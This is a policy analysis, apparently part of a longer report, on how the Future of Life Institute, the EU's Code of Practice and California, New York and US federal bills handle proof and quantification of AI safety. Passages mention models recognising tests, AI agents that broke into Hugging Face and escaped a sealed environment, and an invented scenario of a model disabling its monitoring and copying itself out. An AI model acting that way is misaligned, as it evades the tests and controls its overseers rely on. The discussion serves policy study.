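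### FLI's later requests

Nine days after the date on Aguirre's essay, FLI addressed the Trump administration in much less technical terms. Van Beek (2025) began *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* with the need to protect the presidency from "an out-of-control AI". He had advised John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, for 20 years. He asked for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, but gave no test for identifying them.

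Van Beek also wanted every advanced system to have a regularly tested off switch that stops it automatically when it behaves dangerously. None of his main recommendations would require developers to prove that a system is safe or to quantify its risk.

FLI was vaguer in February 2026. Its *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), written for a meeting in India, urged countries to seek "commensurate safety guarantees from AI developers" but did not explain what would count as a guarantee. The document also suggested that emerging economies jointly demand testing before release, but warned that such testing had become less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. In May, the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked the White House for a pre-release review "with real teeth".

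*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would require independent reviewers to examine a highly autonomous system before it was developed, unless it was obvious that people could control it. Companies would have to test chatbots for harms such as making users more suicidal, as drug companies test drugs. Executives responsible for a system that caused catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. Nobody could develop superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable.

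On 4 December 2026 FLI published another proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. According to FLI's summary, it would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The word "uses" could cover systems that a company runs internally and never releases.

| Document | What the developer must show | To whom, and when | If it cannot, or if harm follows | Standard |
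|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Appropriate measures against risk | An accredited auditor, before release | No certificate; strict liability | Demonstration |
| Russell, July 2023 | Compliance with basic rules; a working off switch | A regulator, before sale | Withdrawal from the market, perhaps fines | Demonstration, with proof later |
| Tegmark, October 2023 | Suitability for release | Auditors and a licensing authority, before training and release | No licence; liability | Demonstration |
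| Aguirre, March 2025 | A risk of major harm below an authorised level | National authorities, mainly before release | No licence; strict liability, criminal penalties | Numerical bound, with proof as an option |
| Van Beek, March 2025 | A working off switch | Not stated; regular tests | Not stated | Demonstration, plus a moratorium |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | "Commensurate" guarantees; test results | Governments, before release | Not stated | Closest to demonstration |
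| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Control over highly autonomous systems; safe chatbots | Independent reviewers, before development or release | Criminal penalties for executives | Demonstration, plus a conditional ban |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2026 | Results of independent safety tests | Independent testers, before use or release | A ban on the most dangerous systems | Demonstration, plus a ban |

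### Softer on evidence, harder on superintelligence

For most powerful systems, FLI still asks lawmakers to require the kind of evidence it wanted in 2023, namely tests and arguments that satisfy an outside reviewer. The prohibitions and penalties it seeks have become harsher. In April 2023 it sought a pause of at least six months and strict liability. By 2026 it was backing an indefinite ban on superintelligence and criminal penalties for executives.

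FLI asks lawmakers to require less evidence than its founders ask of researchers. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right, an AGI that passed every audit in the table might still be uncontrollable. One likely reason for the difference is that a legislature can enforce only what somebody can check, and Russell had told the Senate that nobody could yet write the rule that mattered most. Politics probably matters too. According to daily.dev's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, Tegmark sees child safety as the way to win mandatory testing before release, which could later cover other dangers.

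The ban on superintelligence makes up part of the difference, because a government can forbid something without deciding how anyone would prove it safe. But under most of FLI's proposals, a company could still release a dangerous system that is not superintelligent after it passed tests that FLI itself considers increasingly unreliable. Aguirre's essay is the only document in the table that would require safety to be quantified.

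### A ban by another name?

A standard that no company can meet is in effect a ban, and lawmakers might vote for one without admitting it or even knowing it. This could easily happen with Aguirre's proposal, because it doesn't specify the level of risk. Under the same wording, a regulator could set the level at one in ten a year, which many companies could probably argue they met, or at Russell's one in a hundred million, which would prevent anyone from releasing an RT-3 system.

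Delaying general-purpose AI could be extremely expensive. Russell, one of the leading advocates, told the senators that the technology could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which he valued at about $14 quadrillion. His estimate is speculative, but at a discount rate of 5 per cent it implies that a one-year delay would cost about $670 trillion, more than six times the world's annual output.

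Tegmark told the Senate that after the accident at Three Mile Island, hostile public opinion and reactionary measures made new nuclear plants "costly and infeasible", and that the authorities approved none for more than 30 years. He meant that a disaster can ruin an industry, so early regulation would protect AI companies. But his example also gives critics another argument, because it shows that a government can stop a technology without banning it.

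The advocates acknowledge that their rules might stop some systems. Russell says "so be it" of any product that fails to meet them. Aguirre writes that under strict liability, companies will "likely (and hopefully!)" not build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. He is open about this effect, though a politician who adopted his rules might be less frank.

They reply that the ban would sacrifice few benefits, because people can have most of them without superintelligence. Tegmark told the senators that, with further work, the existing generation of AI could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of. Aguirre favours "Tool AI", systems that may be very capable but stay under human control. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* describes his 2026 essay series as a case for purpose-built tools. However, Russell's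 figure of 14 quadrillion dollars was for AI that can do everything people do, and narrower tools might produce much less.

The exemption for safer systems has also shrunk. In 2023 Tegmark would accept general systems as capable as the brightest people if people could control them. Aguirre would put an autonomous system of that ability in RT-3. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably belong there too, since they acted without supervision and were skilled enough to escape from a sealed environment. Aguirre concedes that greatly improving a system in one of his three properties tends to strengthen the others. Rules written for future AGI could therefore apply to the industry's main products.

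The advocates also say that a ban need not last for ever. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The declaration's conditions for lifting the ban are scientific consensus and public support, not a proof or a number. In a poll published with it, 69 per cent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until "proven safe". However, scientists could reach a consensus without a proof, and the public could reject a system that had one. The declaration does not specify who would decide when developers had met the conditions.

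## What became of quantitative risk thresholds in the EU Code of Practice?

The advocates mostly left open who decides how much risk from a powerful AI model is too much, but the European Union has had to settle it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules for AI developers, each company decides and explains its decision to a regulator. In an earlier draft, from December 2024, companies were to rank risks on a common scale where possible and follow any official guidance on what level was unacceptable. By July 2025 the drafters had dropped the common scale, and a company could describe the size of a risk in words alone.

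### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". This roughly means a large-scale danger to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models. These companies must "assess and mitigate" such risks. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a rule quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

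That threshold is based on computing power, like Aguirre's proposed ban, but crossing it only brings extra duties. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no limit on either.

The Code gives companies a detailed way to carry out these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that follows the Code is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act, and that companies can also comply in other ways. The drafters, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, were more guarded, writing that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, chaired the group on technical safeguards and had co-written the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI.

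### How the text changed

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The draft listed systemic risks for companies to interpret in light of each risk's severity and probability, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*.

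Numerical thresholds came closest to adoption five weeks later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under this draft, companies would define several tiers for each risk, including one at which the risk was unacceptable. Where possible, the tiers would be on a "fixed and comparable scale" across companies. Companies would also follow any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". The AI Office could have used that clause to recommend Russell's limit, or a much looser one, to the whole industry.

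Even so, the December draft did not require companies to calculate a probability. A company could define its tiers by a model's abilities, by harmful scenarios or by expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size). In their drafting principles, the experts suggested that the Code might require companies either to reduce a severe risk or to "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of it. That requirement would be close to what Russell wants, but the experts didn't define "extremely rare", and they left the sentence out of the next draft.

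The December draft also had dozens of numerical targets for procedures. For example, it called for 80 per cent of the tests used for the highest risk tier to be state of the art, and for large companies to spend 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety work. These targets measured a company's effort and would have shown little about how dangerous its model was.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) has no common scale or procedural targets, but it is firmer about estimating risk. Companies would give numerical estimates "where possible and appropriate". For the main risks, they would make "best efforts" to use quantitative indicators that could show when a model was approaching the next tier. The draft suggests the wording "our model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses".

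That preference for numbers is missing from the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which was completed in July. A company must still estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may describe them in words such as "unlikely" and "high" instead of giving numbers.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
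|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | "Can be quantitative as well as qualitative" | In numbers "where possible and appropriate" | "May be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" |
| Risk tiers | For every risk, on a common scale where possible | Compulsory for the main risks, with no common scale | Compulsory for the main risks; "measurable" and defined by the model's abilities |
| Forecasts | When a model will reach each tier | When models will gain dangerous abilities | When a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
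| Procedural targets | Dozens, mostly percentages | None | None |

Some descriptions of the Code are therefore out of date. *Global AI Governance Overview* lists "quantitative risk indicators" among the Code's requirements, which fits the March draft better than the final version.

In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues list eight examples of safeguards, including "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", a phrase that could have come from the advocates. A company that developed such a technique could cite it, but companies are not required to try to develop one.

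### Why the common scale disappeared

The drafters wrote that a common scale "contradicted the flexibility" companies had to define tiers differently. This is true, since a company that measures hacking skill and one that measures expected deaths cannot share a scale. But the drafters could have removed the contradiction by requiring every company to define its tiers by expected harm.

The drafters gave a better reason for changing the rule on forecasts. Respondents had told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than a model's abilities. A company can test whether its model finds security holes in software, but to predict the damage, it would also need to know how many criminals will use the model, what they will attack and how quickly victims will repair their systems. The drafters did not identify the respondents in their notes, so it is unclear how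 much of this pressure came from industry.

The drafters removed some of the procedural targets because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet them without serving their purpose. One target called for an average of two kinds of background evidence, which a company could have supplied with a web search and a short survey. A company could game a limit on the probability of disaster in a different way, by choosing optimistic assumptions.

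Later research partly supports the drafters' caution. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts to replace the companies' various thresholds with common numerical limits that outsiders could audit and governments could eventually enforce. It bases the limits for misuse on expected harm, but sets no such limit for biological weapons, where it finds the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor". If a regulator had required a number for that risk in 2025, it would probably have been a guess.

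Some outsiders had argued for quantitative thresholds anyway. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, favoured tiers based on expected harm, with safeguards specified for each. It argued that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". That is a good reason to write down a limit, but it does not settle whether a regulator or the company should choose it.

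Other groups were more concerned with which risks the draft listed. CDT, a digital-rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had left discrimination and privacy out of the main risks. Hugging Face complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft enshrined two of the "most problematic" categories of risk while weakening transparency. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported regulating the models themselves. Its director compared them to car engines, which governments hold to safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one.

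*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise. Companies must consider a wide range of harms, including harms to fundamental rights, but only four risks are compulsory for everyone: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Every company that signs the safety chapter must therefore assess loss of control, the danger FLI fears most, but does not have to quantify it.

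### What a company has to write down

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can write software for days without supervision. The company needs two documents. The first is a framework, which sets out its general policy on risk. The second is a report on this particular model, which Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI, in his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, likened to the "system cards" that developers already issue with new models. For loss of control, the two documents might contain the following. (All the figures are invented.)

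| Item | What the company might write | Is a number required? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The model disables its monitoring and copies itself to an outside server | No |
| Test results | The model completed 35 per cent of a set of sabotage tasks undetected | Yes, if the test produces a score |
| Samples | Five of the model's attempts, chosen at random | Yes, at least five from each relevant test |
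| Risk estimate | "Probability: unlikely. Impact: high" | Optional |
| Tiers | Tier 2 starts at 20 per cent of the sabotage tasks, and tier 3 at 60 per cent | Usually, because tiers must be "measurable" |
| Safety margin | The company will act as if tier 3 started at 50 per cent | Optional |
| Forecast | A model will reach tier 3 in one to two years | Yes, but a range of dates is enough |
| Reasons for release | Monitoring makes tier 2 acceptable, unless the model learns to evade it | No |
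| Official limit on the probability of disaster | Nothing | Absent |

The company could choose to quantify the risk. Suppose its staff give the model a million tasks a year, and it attempts sabotage in one of every 100,000, or ten times a year. If the monitoring misses one attempt in 100, and one in 1,000 missed attempts leads to a permanent loss of control, the risk is about one in 10,000 a year.

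This is 10,000 times Russell's limit, but the company could still call it acceptable. The AI Office could object that the reasoning was weak or the tiers inappropriate, but it could not point to a figure in the Code that the company had exceeded. A company that wrote "unlikely" would be harder to challenge, because the AI Office would first have to find out what the company meant by the word.

The tiers do limit companies somewhat because, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, companies must define them in advance and so can't adjust their tolerance when they are ready to release a model. But a company can revise its framework between models. The company in the example could move the start of tier 3 from 60 to 80 per cent if it recorded its reasons and sent the AI Office the new version within five business days. It would also have to argue that the revised framework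 was still "state-of-the-art", which would be difficult if its competitors had stricter ones.

A company can also avoid some of the work, such as giving outside evaluators free access, by showing that its model is about as safe as an accepted older one. Models released before the Code's publication can be used for the comparison if there is no good reason to think them unsafe. The comparison may ignore small gains in ability that do not materially increase risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that relying on shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. A fixed limit on risk would help prevent this if companies could measure risk well enough to apply it.

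The drafters were willing to use exact numbers elsewhere, including for deadlines, which are much easier to check than probabilities. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The company's security must also take account of attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million.

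### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

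Although Meta refused to sign the Code, the Act still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it must persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate. In principle, it could do so with a numerical limit stricter than anything in the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

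The regulator is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters had called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. They also worried that hundreds of models might soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold, though they had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies. Without official limits, the staff have to judge each company's reasoning individually, which takes more expertise than checking a number.

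The break-in at Hugging Face happened shortly before the AI Office's new powers began. Brando Benifei, who had been the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to FLI's newsletter (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

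The European Commission has also begun to publish guidance on the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company should own, monitor and oversee each risk. It includes a detailed checklist, but it covers how companies should manage risk, not how much they may take.

The public cannot easily tell how many companies have given the AI Office a number. Companies must show the office their full frameworks and model reports, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risk. They may also remove commercially sensitive information.

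Public evidence suggests that quantitative risk thresholds are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0 per cent for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the company had described its limit only as abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". A year after the Code's publication, FLI's search for the 2026 Index also found no numerical limit on the risk of losing control.

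Quantitative thresholds could still return to the Code. The drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* also explains that the Act relies heavily on official technical standards written by European standards bodies. By the time of a review, the AI Office should have model reports from several companies, which it could use to check whether they mean the same thing by "unlikely".

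## How have American lawmakers responded?

American lawmakers have proposed more of what the campaign wants than they have enacted. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have barred companies from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, but the final laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them. In Congress, three proposals from late 2026 would let the federal government block a model's release. Nobody has enacted a limit on the probability of disaster or a requirement for a mathematical proof, and neither appears to be in the main federal bills.

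### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. A developer would need a written safety plan, defences against theft and a way to shut the model down completely before training began.

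For its first six months, the bill required the plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have to certify its compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. In August 2024, after the industry objected, Wiener replaced this standard with a duty to take "reasonable care". He also dropped the agency and the perjury penalty, and limited fines mostly to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent.

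A developer can show care with evidence about its own conduct, whereas assurance requires evidence about its model. The difference matters most when nobody has good tests, because a developer that ran every available test and learned little would have taken care but could hardly offer assurance. The amendment also meant that the state's attorney general would usually have to persuade a court that a developer had been careless.

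The final bill was still fairly strict. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. But no version required an official to approve a model before release.

FLI supported the bill, although the bill did not require developers to prove or quantify safety. Russell joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

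Its opponents, including large AI companies, venture capital firms and trade groups, argued that words such as "reasonable" were too vague for engineers to apply, that the cost would drive companies out of California, and that the United States would lose ground to China. People who release open models also objected that they could not control what others did with them. The objection most relevant to quantified safety came from Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, who argued that methods for measuring these risks were too immature to support such a law. Wiener replied to his critics that the biggest companies had already promised to do the testing.

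California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. A numerical limit on risk would have answered his objection about model size, because it can apply to any model, but only if someone could measure the risk.

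### What California requires instead

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It applies most fully to developers that have yearly revenue of more than $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

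The framework must include thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose such a risk, but each company sets its own. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for missing strict limits they set themselves. Publicity gives them a reason to promise more, since journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this kind of rule, "implementing and publishing safety frameworks", as the point on which regulators are starting to agree.

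Suppose a company estimates that its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year. An extra safeguard would halve the risk, saving $1 million a year on average, but it would cost $5 million. A court applying a test of reasonable care might well excuse the company for leaving it out. SB 53 would let the company release the model if its own framework allowed that level of risk. A fixed limit of one in a million would require the company to make the risk 1,000 times smaller, whatever the cost.

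California may soon go further. Its lawmakers proposed a moratorium on self-improving AI on 7 December 2026, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. As in California, a developer would judge its own model first, and the attorney general could sue if the judgement was bad. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation.

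Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and replaced much of the text with requirements modelled on SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The amended law applies from January 2027.

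So both states gave up the rule that came closest to the advocates' demand. Its "unreasonable risk" standard set no numerical limit, but a court could have used it to decide that a model was too dangerous to release. Under the surviving laws, a court can decide little more than whether a company published its plan, followed it and told the truth about it.

### A federal bill that mentions probability

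Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began the main effort in the House with a draft in June 2026. They followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which has rules similar to SB 53's for large developers and adds outside verifiers for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years.

The verifier would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable levels as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of each. The company in the cyberattack example would probably pass easily, since almost any popular model is worth more than $2 million a year to its users.

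Extinction would be much harder to outweigh. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion a year, and the verifier values each life at $10 million. The deaths of eight billion people would then cost $80 quadrillion, so the benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of extinction is below about one in 1.6 million a year. Russell's limit is about 60 times stricter, but this is far closer to it than one might expect from a bill with no limit in it. (The benefits and the value of a life are invented.)

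But the verifier might never do that calculation. The bill counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, and a verifier could decide that the risk of extinction is neither. Each verifier would also propose its own measures and methods when it applied for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a company would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. To discourage leniency, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved were inadequately protected.

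A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or up to 90 days based on a final one. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. If the company challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Drug law, by contrast, generally requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

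The July bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model could fall outside the rules if developers learned to build it with less computing power.

### Three proposals in December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although the two are still talking. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

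Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the checking and what happens if the government does nothing.

- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so a company without approval would have to wait. Independent organisations would do the testing.
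- **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- **The FRONTIER Act** still relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. It would not require approval before release.

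The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence Aguirre asked for, although he also wanted a licence to be required before development. Government standards under the SAFE AI Act could in principle set a limit on the probability of disaster, or even require a proof for some narrow component. But Hashim and colleagues mention no such limit or proof in any of the three bills, and the July version of FRONTIER lets the verifier judge how much risk is acceptable.

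The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require a company to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". For example, CAISI might accept a promise that the length of task a model can complete will at most double in six months. Such a bound is much easier to check than a probability. It might also reduce the risk, but nobody could say by how much. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

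CAISI would need enough skilled staff to do all this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an AI developer's plan for federal law, warned that a rule requiring tests before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggested that government testers might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

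### Other ideas in Congress

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led the 2023 Senate hearing at which Russell described how AI might one day be provably safe. That September they proposed licensing advanced AI, and in 2025 they introduced a bill, S. 2938, that would have the Energy Department test it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. Under the text published by Congress.wiki, officials would then use the results to recommend standards and licensing rules. The senators thus took up part of Russell's case by proposing that the government try to estimate the risk before anyone decides how much is acceptable, which is a sensible order if the tests are good.

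Some legislators prefer narrower rules that engineers could check directly. In July, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a proposal by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Russell had asked the Senate for the same off switch. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). An inspector who watches a company shut down a cooperative model gets only weak evidence that the company could shut down a model that resisted.

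In September, senators were also negotiating a bill that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would have overridden state laws. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence avoids the question of how much evidence is enough. Barrett reported that it would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

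### Secret tests and outside auditors

The White House has moved faster than Congress, but less openly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a change in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed the security risks and tried to override state laws.

In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not licensing. Yet the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing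 system in practice. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would write the administration's existing approach into law.

The criteria are not public, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government is holding companies to a strict limit on risk or to no consistent standard. FLI wanted somebody other than the company to decide whether a model was safe enough, and in a sense it has got this, but it also asked for rules that the public could see and a court could enforce.

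The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a little more open. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors who check those controls may also learn little about the chance that a model escapes them.

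### How legislators talk about evidence

Supporters of the new bills talk about showing that AI is safe, but in ordinary language. Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Jacobs wanted safety never to depend on "a company's promise". Both comments appear in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for independent monitors inside the companies. Like FLI, all three want an outsider to check the evidence, but none of them said how strong the evidence must be.

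FLI itself has presented the issue to Congress in much the same way. In September it signed a letter to Senate leaders calling for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). None of the letter's requests would require legislators to mention a probability.

Other politicians reject any strict rules. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, told a hearing in May 2025 that even regulation that looks benign could stifle innovation and lose the country its lead in AI. Obernolte takes a middle position. He sponsored the July bill, but in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) he said Congress must act "without undermining American innovation".

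Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have made the clearest case against writing technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than legislation. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for licensing verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". This argument, like the older complaint that AI rules soon go out of date, is a stronger objection to naming particular tests in a statute than to limiting the risk. Freedman's point about measurement is harder to answer, because a verifier who can't measure the risk can't weigh it against the benefits.

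The industry's complaints about vagueness and about rigid rules conflict with each other. A company that finds "reasonable care" too vague should welcome a numerical standard, if it could work out whether its model met it. Cost is a stronger objection for small developers than for large ones. For a company that has spent $10 billion on AI, even a $50 million yearly assessment would add only 0.5 per cent to that sum. Delay would hurt such a company more, particularly if a Chinese competitor faced none. American rules can apply to Chinese models sold in the United States, but not to those used in China.

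In 2025 investors and technology executives put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. The group warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the AI race. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress.

### Will any of it pass?

The patchwork argument has lost support in Washington. The June draft in the House included a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it worse than nothing. The July bill targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

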